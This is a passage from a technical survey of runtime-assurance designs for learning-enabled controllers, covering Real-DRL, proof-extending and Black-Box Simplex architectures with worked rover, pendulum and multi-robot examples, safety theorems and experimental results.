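Cao and colleagues ran the cart-pole experiment entirely in simulation. They trained the controller with random pushes and random friction, then moved it to a second simulator whose friction was outside the training range. The cart had to stay within 0.9 m of the centre and the tilt within 0.8 radians.

They compared the full design with the pre-trained controller and with a controller that kept learning without a fallback. They ran all three from three starting states after two, three, four and five episodes of further learning, each up to 1,500 steps long. Only the full design always stayed inside the envelope. Its reward also rose faster and more steadily across five random seeds. The paper shows these results as plots and gives no failure rates.

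The other experiment used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The controller had learned to walk at 0.6 m/s in simulation, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s. Its body height had to stay within 0.12 m of 0.24 m, and there were limits on its speed and on how far and how fast it could turn. Each episode lasted 15 seconds.

The pre-trained controller broke the safety limits, and so did a controller that had learned on the robot for 20 episodes without a fallback. The full design stayed within those limits from its first episode. In the 20th episode, after 300 seconds of learning, Cao and colleagues turned the fallback off and the robot still walked safely. These few runs on one robot show that the fallback can handle a real mismatch between the simulator and the robot, but they can't reveal rare failures.

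### Real-DRL

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) develops the idea further with a network that can learn from scratch and doesn't need a linear part. It also changes the trigger, the error bound and the way the network learns.

The designer shrinks the plant's safety limits by a fixed factor to get a self-learning region, where the network controls the plant. The fallback controls it in the teaching region, between the shrunken limits and the real ones. For example, if the tilt limit is 0.2 radians and the factor is 0.6, the fallback takes over at 0.12 radians. With χ = 0.25, it aims for 0.03, and its patch might extend 0.16 to either side, from −0.13 to 0.19, which is inside the real limit. Control returns to the network once the state is back in the self-learning region, so there is no fixed dwell time.

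The theorem in *Real-DRL* shows that the plant stays safe while the fallback drives and gets back to the self-learning region in a finite number of steps. It also shows that the fallback's commands stay within the actuators' limits, which the earlier theorem leaves out. Its error bound is a constant, h(e)ᵀP̂h(e) ≤ κ, so the error no longer has to vanish at the target. The squared distance V = eᵀP̂e then satisfies

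V(next step) ≤ α V + (1 + 1/φ) κ,

where α is below 1 and φ is a positive design parameter. In the long run, V can't stay above (1 + 1/φ)κ / (1 − α). The design requires this level to be low enough that the plant gets back to the self-learning region.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may fail in conditions such as snow squalls. They include a mechanism that estimates the model error from the measured state and adds a compensating command if the bound is violated. The theorem still relies on the bound. It also assumes that the triggering state is exactly on the boundary of the self-learning region, so the overshoot problem remains.

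For learning, Real-DRL has two replay buffers, one for samples from each region. Near-accidents are rare, so a random batch from a single buffer would contain few of them. In Real-DRL, the number of teaching samples in a batch of size L is

L × (ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂), rounded up and at most L,

where V(s) is now the height of the plant's current state and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings. With L = 5, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, a plant at height 0.5 learns from three teaching samples and two of its own. At height 1, all five are teaching samples.

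Mao and colleagues compared six designs on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross uneven, icy ground and avoid obstacles while passing through four waypoints. They tested each design after 4,500 training episodes. CLF-DRL and Phy-DRL are learned controllers that have rewards designed for safety but no fallback. The continual learning machine starts from a Phy-DRL controller.

| Design | Result | Waypoints | Time | Energy |
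|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – | – |
| Real-DRL's fallback alone | finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The last two rows are the most informative because both designs use the same fallback. Adding the network cut travel time by 18% and energy by 19%. But the table gives only one outcome per design, and the other designs with a monitor had different fallbacks. Neural Simplex's collision suggests that its fallback or plant model didn't suit this terrain, and is weak evidence about how its network learns.

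Real-DRL also kept a real four-legged robot within the limits under three combinations of disturbances, which included kicks, sideways pushes, loads of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back and disturbed commands. In cart-pole experiments that removed one feature at a time, learning was slower and less stable without the teaching samples. With a single buffer, the trained network was less safe in rare situations. The fallback rarely stepped in after episode 50.

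### Correcting the command or punishing it

Phan and colleagues store the network's unrecoverable command with a penalty. The continual learning machine instead stores the fallback's command minus the linear part F s, because its advanced controller's command is the sum of that linear part and a learned part. If the fallback pushes with 8 N where the linear part would have pushed with 5 N, the sample contains a learned command of 3 N. Real-DRL has no linear part, so it stores the fallback's whole command.

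The networks that Phan and colleagues trained on the fallback's replacement commands had no samples of dangerous commands to learn from. The continual learning machine does collect such samples, because it triggers only after a command has pushed the plant over the threshold. Under the correction rule as printed, that command stays in the buffer with the state it led to, so the network learns from it as well as from the correction.

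Real-DRL's published pseudocode stores the network's sample only if the plant is still in the self-learning region after the command. The command that caused the takeover is therefore missing from both buffers. Teaching samples still improved learning in the cart-pole experiment, but Mao and colleagues compared training with and without them, and didn't test penalties with the same fallback.

Neither this experiment nor the microgrid experiment by Damare and colleagues shows which kind of sample works better. A designer can use both, as Damare and colleagues did.

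### Extending the region with proofs made during operation

The continual learning machine and Real-DRL compute a new patch for each takeover and don't reuse it. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) instead keep one fallback and expand its recoverable region whenever they prove that more states belong to it.

The offline stage models the plant and the fallback as hybrid systems with linear equations in each mode. The HyPro tool then computes sets that together contain every state the plant could reach under the fallback from a chosen starting set. If a new set lies entirely inside those already computed, the computation has reached a fixpoint, so the plant can't reach any new states and the result holds for unlimited time. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, together they form a recoverable region. The sets are slightly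 too large and the errors add up, so the proven region is often smaller than the true one.

During operation, the decision module gives control to the fallback when the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the plant out of the proven region. The system then examines the state that the command would have led to.

- It computes what the plant could do under the fallback from that state. If this is safe, it adds the state, and all the states reachable from it, to the region.
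- If it can't prove this, it searches for a repair, which is a finite list of commands that brings the plant from the suspicious state back into the region.

In the earlier pendulum example, the fallback would still catch the rod in time from a state outside the ellipse. The first time the network proposes a command that leads to that state, the fallback takes over. The system then proves that the rod would return safely to the ellipse, and from then on the network may enter that state. The proof is only useful if it also covers a small set of states around that one, because the plant will almost never return to exactly the same state.

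The original induction still holds, because every state in the enlarged region has a proof. A proof can take longer than a control step, since the fallback is in control while the computation runs. A slow proof only delays the extension of the region. The system needs fewer new proofs as the advanced controller returns to states already checked. A network that continues to learn may keep reaching new states, which makes this method less efficient for designs that retrain.

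The specification can include deadlines as well as unsafe states. For example, it can require a robot to reach a charger within ten minutes whenever its battery is low. The method adds a clock to the plant's model and treats a missed deadline as an unsafe state, so whether a state is recoverable also depends on the time left. Maderbacher and colleagues know of no other Simplex design that enforces such rules. Their 2023 conference paper, *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, describes an earlier version of the method without the repair step, which they added in the 2025 version.

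### Choosing among regions computed in advance

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Georg Jäger and colleagues move nearly all the computation offline. They argue that proofs computed during operation may miss deadlines on small computers. That risk is greatest for designs that need the proof before they can send a command.

The example is a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a path. How well a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a region valid for every bend is needlessly small. The offline work for one fallback has two stages.

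1. An algorithm finds an ellipsoid around the path from which the fallback recovers on any bend in the planned range.
2. For each narrow range of curvature, the algorithm divides the possible states into cells. It computes where the robot could go from each cell over 3.5 seconds, and accepts the cell if the robot always stays within 1 m and reaches the ellipsoid. It splits cells that fail and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

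This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. Jäger and colleagues tried 24 settings of a path-following controller and kept two. One drives at 1 m/s and has the largest region, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster.

During operation, the decision module estimates the curvature of the path ahead and, for each fallback, intersects the regions stored for that range of curvature. It accepts the advanced controller's command if the predicted state is in at least one of these intersections. If no fallback qualifies, the one that qualified for the previous command takes over. It may later hand control to a faster fallback, and the advanced controller resumes once the robot is inside the ellipsoid. Over 81,749 control cycles of 50 ms each, a decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst.

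The proof for the intersection appears to have a gap when the curvature changes during a recovery. From a state in both the left-bend and right-bend regions, the fallback recovers if the path bends the same way throughout the recovery. But on a left bend, the fallback could take the robot outside the region for the right bend, and if the path changes direction while the robot is there, neither proof applies. The ellipsoid is valid for all bends, so the problem ends once the robot reaches it. In 4,000 simulated runs on paths with random bends, with a fault that reversed the steering, the largest deviation was 0.982 m, so none broke the limit.

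In those simulations, the robot followed the same equations as the proof, which leave out wheel slip and acceleration limits, and predicting one control step ahead was enough. The real robot needed a longer prediction, so Jäger and colleagues extended it, which makes the module switch earlier. This table totals their tests on circular tracks, again with faults in the steering.

| Steps predicted | Times the fallback took over | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
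|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

All three violations with a ten-step prediction happened when the module could use both fallbacks, the design's distinguishing feature. In a final test on an urban track, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver controlled the robot, and the module predicted 12 steps ahead. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path in all three runs. The number of steps came from trial runs, so the real robot's safety margin depends on testing, and the proof covers only the simplified model.

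## Black-Box Simplex and its stored fallback plan

Every design so far relies on a fallback controller with a safety proof, which engineers either finish before the system runs or leave a solver to complete during operation. In 2021, Usama Mehmood, Stanley Bak, Scott Smolka and Scott Stoller introduced the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, which keeps the plant safe without such a proof, even if the fallback is a neural network or an optimization program that sometimes gives wrong answers. The survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought: one requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other assumes nothing about the backup controller. Black-Box Simplex belongs to the second school, but its decision module must still be correct.

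The design works because checking a plan is easier than proving a controller safe. A safety proof has to cover every state from which the controller might take over. A plan is a fixed list of commands for the plant's current state, so the decision module can simulate it and check the resulting states.

### One control step

The baseline controller in this design is called a look-ahead baseline controller because it proposes a sequence of commands instead of one. The decision module always stores one such sequence. It accepts a new sequence only if that sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the plant stays safe if it follows the sequence to the end and then repeats the last command forever.

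In each control step, the advanced controller passes its command to the look-ahead baseline controller instead of the decision module. The baseline controller builds a plan that begins with this command and continues with commands that should bring the plant to a state where safety is easy to maintain. The rest of the step looks like this in pseudocode:

```
s = a plan that is permanently safe from the starting state

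at every control step:
    x = current state of the plant
    z = advanced_controller(x)
    t = lookahead_baseline(x, z)      # a list that begins with z
    if t is ready and passes the safety check before the deadline:
        s = t
    send s[0] to the plant
    if s has more than one command:
        remove s[0] from s
```

When the module accepts a new plan, the plant receives that plan's first command, which comes from the advanced controller. If the module rejects the plan, the plant receives the next command from the old plan. The same happens if the advanced controller crashes or gets stuck in a loop, as long as the module stops waiting at the deadline.

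Many kinds of program can supply the plans. One is model predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes a list of future commands using a model of the plant. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, point out that a controller that gives only one command at a time can build a plan if it is run repeatedly in a simulation of the plant. They keep the two controllers separate, even though neither is proven safe, because a fallback is easier to design if it doesn't also have to complete the mission. Engineers can also use existing controllers for either job.

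### Four steps of a braking rover

The rover from the earlier sections has control steps of 0.1 s and brakes that slow it by 1.6 m/s². It is driving towards a wall at 0.8 m/s and must never come closer than 0.21 m. Commands are accelerations, so a command of 0 holds the current speed. The look-ahead baseline controller always proposes a plan that applies the network's command, brakes until the rover stops, and then commands 0. This plan is permanently safe if the rover stops at least 0.21 m from the wall, because repeating the command 0 keeps the rover stationary.

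The rover starts 0.55 m from the wall, and the stored plan is to brake for five steps. This table shows what happens next.

| Step | Distance and speed at the start | Network's command | Where the new plan would stop the rover | Decision | Command sent | Stored plan after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 m, 0.80 m/s | 0 | 0.270 m | accepted | 0 | brake 5 times, then 0 |
| 2 | 0.470 m, 0.80 m/s | 0 | 0.190 m | rejected | −1.6 | brake 4 times, then 0 |
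| 3 | 0.398 m, 0.64 m/s | −0.8 | 0.238 m | too late | −1.6 | brake 3 times, then 0 |
| 4 | 0.342 m, 0.48 m/s | 0 | 0.222 m | accepted | 0 | brake 3 times, then 0 |

In step 2, holding the speed for another step would leave too little room to brake, so the module rejects the plan and the rover starts following the plan from step 1. The plan in step 3 is safe, but the check doesn't finish in time, so the rover brakes harder than necessary. In step 4, the network regains control.

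The module has to throw the late plan away. It was safe for a rover moving at 0.64 m/s, but by step 4 the rover has slowed to 0.48 m/s. If the rover followed the late plan from there, it would brake for too long and then roll backwards at 0.16 m/s for as long as the last command was repeated.

### The definitions

Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, state the design formally. The plant moves from state xᵢ to

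xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ),

where uᵢ is the command and wᵢ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a set that the designer specifies. A state is admissible if it meets all the safety requirements and physical limits. The theorems use these terms:

- A command sequence is **permanently safe** from a state if the plant's state is admissible now and at every later step when the plant follows the sequence and then repeats its last command, whatever disturbances from the set occur.
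- A command is **recoverable** if a permanently safe sequence exists from the state that the command leads to, for every possible disturbance.
- A decision module is **correct** if it accepts only permanently safe sequences.
- A decision module is **optimal** if it accepts a sequence exactly when the sequence is permanently safe.

In Black-Box Simplex, a command is recoverable if a safe plan exists afterwards, even if the system's own baseline controller would never find it. In the Neural Simplex Architecture, recoverability depends on what one particular fallback can do after the command.

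The definitions cover only the plant's state at each control step. As with the barrier test for the microgrid, the plant could be unsafe between steps, so the module's simulation also has to check the states in between.

### The safety theorem

The safety theorem assumes that the decision module is correct and that the first stored plan is permanently safe from the starting state. The plant's state is then admissible at every step, whatever the advanced controller and the look-ahead baseline controller output.

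The proof uses induction over control steps to show that the stored plan is always permanently safe from the plant's current state. This is true at the start by assumption. Suppose it is true at step i.

1. The module either keeps the stored plan or replaces it with the new one. The stored plan is permanently safe by assumption, and a correct module accepts a new plan only if it is permanently safe too. Either way, the plan in storage is now permanently safe from xᵢ.
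2. The plant receives the first command of that plan and moves to xᵢ₊₁. The plan was safe for every allowed disturbance, including the one that has just occurred. The remaining commands therefore keep the plant safe from xᵢ₊₁ under every disturbance that could follow. If the plan had only one command, the module keeps it, and the same argument applies.

So the stored plan is permanently safe from xᵢ₊₁, which completes the induction. A permanently safe plan can only start from an admissible state, so the plant's state is admissible at every step.

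The original Simplex proof uses induction to show that the plant's state stays inside a recoverable region. The Black-Box Simplex proof uses induction to show that the system maintains a single stored plan, so designers don't have to compute a region. The design therefore suits nonlinear plants, for which there is no general way to find a recoverable region and a matching fallback.

Earlier designs also fall back on a stored plan. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), an optimizer looks for a plan that starts with the learned controller's command and ends in a known safe set. If it can't find one, the system follows the plan from an earlier step. Sheikhi and colleagues cite even older trajectory planners that are similar, but note that they only work with model predictive control. Black-Box Simplex accepts plans from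 any source.

### Controllers that keep learning, and the return of control

The proof does not assume that a controller always gives the same output in the same state. Each new plan could come from a different program, so the theorem also covers a network whose weights change between steps. In Black-Box Simplex, both the advanced controller and the fallback can safely keep learning, whereas in the Neural Simplex Architecture only the advanced controller can.

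Storing the commands themselves is important if the fallback controller learns, because retraining can change the controller but not the stored commands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes an earlier design whose recovery controller can be arbitrary, including one trained by reinforcement learning. According to Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, that design simulates the learned controller for one step and the backup controller after that, and runs the backup controller if the check fails. On a predictable plant, an unchanged backup controller repeats the commands from the last successful simulation, so the plant is safe. If retraining changes the backup controller after that simulation, the controller may issue unchecked commands.

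Black-Box Simplex doesn't need a separate reverse switching condition, because control returns to the advanced controller as soon as the module accepts a new plan, as in step 4 of the rover example. Under the Neural Simplex Architecture's switching rule, the network's first command after it regains control can reach the plant unchecked. Black-Box Simplex avoids this because every command, apart from those in the initial plan, comes from a plan that has passed the check.

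The design doesn't prevent control from switching back and forth. After step 4, the rover is 0.294 m from the wall and moving at 0.48 m/s. If the network proposes to hold this speed again, the new plan would stop the rover 0.174 m from the wall, and the module rejects it. Sheikhi and colleagues saw control switch repeatedly in crowded groups of robots while the robots made no progress. A designer can add any of the earlier return tests, such as a minimum time under the old plan, as an extra condition for accepting a new plan. This doesn't affect safety, because a correct module is allowed to reject safe plans.

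The same freedom lets a module combine plans. With several robots, one dangerous pair would normally force all of them back to the stored plan. Sheikhi and colleagues instead switch robots to their stored commands one at a time until the mixed plan passes the check. If no mixture passes, every robot ends up with its stored commands, which are safe.

### The transparency theorem

A decision module that rejects every plan is correct by definition. If the rover starts at rest with the plan "0", this module keeps it safe by never letting it move. Because the safety theorem doesn't show that the system is useful, Sheikhi and colleagues also prove a transparency theorem. A runtime assurance system is transparent if it leaves a well-behaved advanced controller in control.

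The advanced controller's command reaches the plant at every step if all of these hold:

1. In every state the plant visits, the advanced controller's command is recoverable.
2. The look-ahead baseline controller is optimal. Whenever a permanently safe plan that begins with the advanced controller's command exists, it produces such a plan, though not necessarily the same one.
3. The decision module is optimal.

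The proof uses the same argument at each step. The command is recoverable, so some permanently safe plan begins with it. The baseline controller therefore produces such a plan, the module accepts it, and the plan's first command goes to the plant.

The first line of the proof is true only if a "recoverable" command is one for which a single plan covers every disturbance. Suppose a gust can push a drone either left or right in a narrow passage, and the drone must then steer back the other way. A safe sequence exists after either gust, but no single plan works for both, and the module has to accept the plan before the gust arrives. The drone's command is therefore not recoverable, and the module may override it even if a pilot who could see the gust could steer back safely.

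Real systems rarely meet the second and third conditions. An optimal baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, which is a hard search problem for most plants. An optimal module must recognize every safe plan. If the rover's module only accepts plans that end with the rover at rest, it rejects the permanently safe plan of turning in a small circle forever.

The theorem is more useful for diagnosing overrides. If the module overrides the advanced controller, then the command wasn't recoverable, the baseline controller failed to find a safe plan, or the module rejected a safe one. If the rover can only brake, the command in step 2 wasn't recoverable, and retraining the network would help. In step 3, the command was recoverable and the plan was safe, but the module's check was too slow. A faster computer would have prevented that override, while retraining the network would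 not help.

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a related design, gatekeeper, that reduces overrides of this kind. Gatekeeper also keeps its old plan if it finds no valid new one, but each of its plans can follow the mission controller for many steps before the fallback begins. Suppose the rover is 1 m from the wall at 0.8 m/s and can hold its speed for seven steps and still stop in time. If the check at the next step is late, the rover keeps driving if its stored plan contains those seven steps, but brakes if the plan contains only one of the network's commands. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the mission controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

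Black-Box Simplex allows longer plans of this kind because the designer chooses what follows the first command. To build one, the baseline controller would have to get the advanced controller's later commands by running it in simulation.

### What engineers still have to trust

This table compares the parts that must be correct for the safety guarantee to hold in Black-Box Simplex and in the Neural Simplex Architecture, as Phan and colleagues describe the latter.

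| | Neural Simplex | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | untrusted | untrusted |
| Baseline controller | needs a proof that it keeps the plant safe from every state in its recoverable region | untrusted |
| Decision module | must block every command that takes the plant out of the region | must reject every plan that isn't permanently safe, and store plans correctly |
| Plant model | must be accurate for the offline proof and for one step of prediction | must be accurate for the full length of each plan |
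| At the start | a state in the recoverable region | a permanently safe plan |

Black-Box Simplex moves much of the work from the offline proof to the decision module. The rover's original module compares a distance with a formula, while the new one simulates an entire plan at every step and must also compute reachable sets if the plant is uncertain. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* lists this added complexity and the need to check plans quickly as the design's main drawbacks.

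Simplex was meant to protect the system with a core simple enough to verify, and a module that contains a simulator is less simple. But engineers only have to verify this module once, and can then change either controller without a new proof. Sheikhi and colleagues describe the result as a problem of "performance optimization", because a check that finishes too late reduces performance but does not compromise safety.

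The two designs also behave differently if the network fails permanently. A verified baseline controller can run the plant indefinitely, as the droop controller does on the microgrid. A stored plan ends in a standstill or some other constant command, which stays in effect unless the module accepts a new plan. An unverified fallback that works most of the time would normally supply a new plan, but nothing guarantees that it will.

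### A safe plan at the start

The theorem applies only to a system that starts with a permanently safe plan. Sheikhi and colleagues argue that one plan for the starting state should be much easier to provide than a controller that is safe from every state the advanced controller may reach. For a parked rover, the plan is a single command to stay put. An aircraft already in the air needs something like a circling pattern, which engineers have to check before they hand over control. Agrawal and Panagou also require a valid plan at the start, for the same reason.

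The set of admissible states must also stay the same or change only in ways the module allows for. If a box falls in front of the rover, the module checks every new plan against the box, but the stored plan passed its check before the box was there. A new plan may still avoid the box. If the fallback doesn't find such a plan, the rover follows the stored one and hits the box.

### A final state that the module can judge

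A simulation covers a limited number of steps, so it cannot show by itself that a plan is safe forever. The module therefore also needs a condition on the plan's final state, and the designer has to prove that meeting it guarantees safety from then on. For the rover, the condition is that it has stopped far enough from the wall. This proof is much smaller than a proof about a fallback controller, but the safety guarantee depends on it in the same way.

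For plants that can't stop, Sheikhi and colleagues suggest a local controller that stabilizes the plant near a resting point. The baseline controller only has to bring the plant into the small region where the local controller works, and the local controller keeps it there. Planning lets the plant go anywhere from which a plan leads back to this region, which addresses the earlier objection that local controllers confine the plant to a small region. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the same effect in predictive safety filters, where the final set can be small and simple because online planning enlarges the region from which the system is provably safe.

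However, this solution requires a verified controller again, though it only has to work in a small region. It also goes beyond the published definition, in which a plan ends by repeating one command. Sheikhi and colleagues mention that a plan could instead repeat its last several commands, which would allow holding patterns, but they don't develop the idea.

### A plan that the plant follows blindly

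Unlike a baseline controller, which reads the plant's state at every step and can correct for disturbances, a stored plan is a fixed list of commands. It doesn't react to anything that happens after the check, so small errors can add up.

Suppose uneven ground can change the rover's speed by up to 0.02 m/s in each step. The plan from step 1 of the example would stop the rover 0.27 m from the wall, with 0.06 m to spare, and then repeat the command 0. If the ground pushes the rover towards the wall at every step, the rover uses up that margin within a second. No plan that ends with zero acceleration, including this one, is permanently safe, because the speed can keep growing. The rover needs a final command such as "lock the wheels". Black-Box Simplex allows this because its model of the plant includes the low-level controllers that carry out commands, and these can use feedback. Engineers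 then have to trust the low-level controller as part of the plant.

The inverted pendulum is a harder case because, in the simplified model, a small difference in tilt grows exponentially under a fixed list of commands. If two one-metre pendulums receive identical commands but start with tilts 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees) apart, they are more than 0.4 radians apart after a little over two seconds. At least one has then passed the 0.2-radian limit. A module whose tilt estimate is accurate only to within 0.001 radians can therefore never accept a plan, however good the planner is. The published design can't protect this classical Simplex example if the commands go straight to the motor. It could if a trusted low-level controller kept the rod balanced and the plan only specified where the cart should go.

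Another solution is to put feedback into the plan. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), the stored backup is a set of feedback rules instead of a fixed list of commands. These rules meet the constraints under every disturbance within the assumed bounds and return the system to the safe set within a fixed number of steps. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, use a backup controller that keeps the plant inside a tube around its planned path. They estimate the tube's size from sampled runs, so their guarantee holds with high probability instead of for every disturbance.

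The safety theorem would still hold if the stored plan contained feedback rules, provided the module checked them against every allowed disturbance. The induction requires only that the remaining steps of a safe plan are still safe once the first has been executed, which is true whether the plan lists rules or commands.

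## Checking a fallback plan before the next control step

The decision module in Black-Box Simplex checks each plan by simulating its commands and then testing whether the plant's last state meets a final condition. Engineers have proved that this condition guarantees safety from then on.

### Final conditions

For many machines, the final condition is that they have stopped in a safe place. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road and stop, and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site.

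Vehicles that keep moving need a geometric condition. Suppose two vehicles hold constant velocities. Let p be the position of one relative to the other, and v the rate at which p changes. After t seconds, the squared distance between them is

|p + vt|² = |p|² + 2(p·v)t + |v|²t².

As t grows, this expression can fall and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall. If the distance is growing now, it will therefore grow forever. If it is shrinking, it will reach a minimum of

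√(|p|² − (p·v)²/|v|²)

and then grow. A module can calculate this number for every pair of vehicles without simulating anything after the end of the plan.

A plan for an inverted pendulum has to end in a region where a local controller can hold the plant. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Osbert Bastani builds this region in two steps.

1. Approximate the plant near its resting point by a linear model, and compute the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller of the form u = Kx. The calculation also gives a matrix P for which xᵀPx falls at every step of the linear model, like the pendulum's height function.
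2. Find the largest ε for which two things are true in every state with xᵀPx ≤ ε: the plant is within its limits, and its real, nonlinear equations don't let xᵀPx rise in the next step.

A plant that starts in this region never leaves it. The second step requires proving that certain polynomials are never negative, which is hard in general. The solver therefore looks only for polynomials it can write as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Any region it finds is valid, though a larger one may exist.

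The method needs polynomial equations, and the equations of motion for a pole on a cart aren't polynomial. Bastani replaced them with a fifth-degree approximation and notes that the guarantee then no longer strictly holds. But at his tilt limit of 0.15 radians, a fifth-degree approximation of sin θ is off by only about two parts in a billion.

### Robots crossing a circle

Sheikhi and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated robots that start at rest, evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units. Each robot has to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. The commands are accelerations, and each control step lasts 0.3 s.

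Both controllers use model predictive control to plan ten steps ahead for all the robots together. The advanced controller's optimizer trades off progress towards the targets against distance between the robots. The baseline controller's simpler goal is to move the robots out of the circle while keeping them apart. Neither controller has a hard constraint against collisions, and the optimizer may not find the best solution. The researchers also limited its iterations so that both controllers would sometimes give unsafe commands.

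Each plan consists of the advanced controller's command, ten commands from the baseline controller and a final acceleration of zero. The module accepts the plan if

- every pair of robots is at least 1.7 units apart at every step, and
- in the final state, the straight paths along which the robots are heading don't cross.

In a run with seven robots, the baseline controller proposed a plan at step 11 that would have left two robots on crossing paths. The module rejected it, and the stored plan moved the robots safely apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units.

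The module in this study is not quite correct in the theorem's sense, because robots can come too close even if their paths don't cross. Suppose two robots drive along parallel lines 1 unit apart. The one in front moves at a speed of 0.5, and the other is 3 units behind it and moves at 1.5. They start more than 3 units apart and their paths never cross, but three seconds later the faster robot passes the slower one at a distance of 1 unit. The formula for the minimum distance gives √(10 − 9) = 1, so a module that used it would reject the plan.

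The module could also miss a violation between two steps. Each robot has a top speed of 2, so two robots can move up to 1.2 units relative to each other in one step. They could be 1.7 units apart at two successive checks and only 1.59 units apart in between. Checking against a limit of 1.81 instead of 1.7 would prevent this.

### Reachable sets for a whole plan

If sensors are noisy or disturbances push the robots around, the module has to replace the simulation with reachable sets. Sheikhi and colleagues represent these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ, called generators, and it contains every point

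c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ

in which each a is between −1 and 1. Two generators at right angles give a rectangle, and extra generators can cut off its corners.

Zonotopes suit linear plants because one control step turns a zonotope into another zonotope. If the next state is Ax + Bu, the centre c becomes Ac + Bu and each generator g becomes Ag. The module can therefore track infinitely many states with a few matrix multiplications. Disturbances add new generators at each step. The furthest a coordinate can be from its value at the centre is the sum of the absolute values of that coordinate in all the generators.

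For example, a robot might move along a line, with its position and velocity each uncertain by 0.1. The generators are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), where the first number is position and the second is velocity. After one step of 0.3 s, the second generator becomes (0.03, 0.1), because an error in velocity causes an error in position. After 12 steps it is (0.36, 0.1), and the robot's position is uncertain by 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46.

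The seven-robot system has 28 state variables, two for position and two for velocity per robot. Sheikhi and colleagues timed the check in two situations, using Python code on a laptop.

- With sensor errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's position and velocity, the zonotope has 112 generators throughout. Computing bounds on the reachable set for the whole plan takes about 1.5 ms.
- With a disturbance of up to 0.02 in every state variable at every step, the zonotope gains 28 generators per step and ends with 364. The computation takes about 2 ms.

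These times are less than 1% of a control step, although they don't include the two optimizers. The size of the sets is a bigger problem than the computation time. By the same arithmetic as before, the disturbances make each robot's position uncertain by about 0.64 along each axis after 12 steps, so two robots could end up 1.27 closer than planned in one direction. The controllers ignore this uncertainty when they propose plans, and a module that allows for it would reject more of those plans.

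The final condition also has to hold for every state in the last set. If sensor errors are the only source of uncertainty, the module can check the condition for all the velocities the robots might have. If there is a new disturbance at every step, a plan that ends in zero acceleration can't be permanently safe, for the same reason as with the rover on uneven ground.

### Mixing plans in a crowd

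The successful run with 12 robots wasn't typical. In the journal version of their paper, Sheikhi and colleagues repeatedly ran the system for 200 steps with 11 to 16 robots. They compared the original module with one that mixes new and stored plans. The table shows the share of robots that reached or came very close to their targets, and the average final distance from the target.

| Robots | Original: success | Original: distance | Mixed plans: success | Mixed plans: distance |
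|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 19.8 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 12 | 8% | 22.9 | 99% | 0.1 |
| 13 | 0% | 31.8 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0% | 29.0 | 88% | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0% | 25.2 | 80% | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0% | 24.3 | 59% | 10.0 |

With the original module and 12 or more robots, the robots ended up further from their targets than their starting distance of 20 units. The stored plan drives every robot out of the circle, even if only two are in danger. When the advanced controller regains control, the robots head back in and the cycle repeats.

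The paper says each experiment was repeated 20 times, but the averages and standard deviations for the original module with 11 and 12 robots match 5 and 1 successes, respectively, in 12 runs. The difference between the two modules is so large that this discrepancy hardly affects the comparison.

Mixing plans adds computing time because the module may have to repeat its check once for every robot. When the check finds that two robots would collide, the module switches one of them back to its stored commands, which keeps the number of repeats low.

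This approach needs one central module that knows the state and commands of every robot. In the distributed Simplex design by Mehmood and colleagues, each robot has its own module, which uses only what the robot can sense about itself and its neighbours, and switches controllers independently. For each pair of neighbours, a barrier function limits the combined effect of their commands, and each robot's fallback keeps to half of that limit. The robots then don't have to agree on anything, but the fallback rules out some safe commands, and engineers have to verify the fallback in advance.

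### Aircraft with neural-network fallbacks

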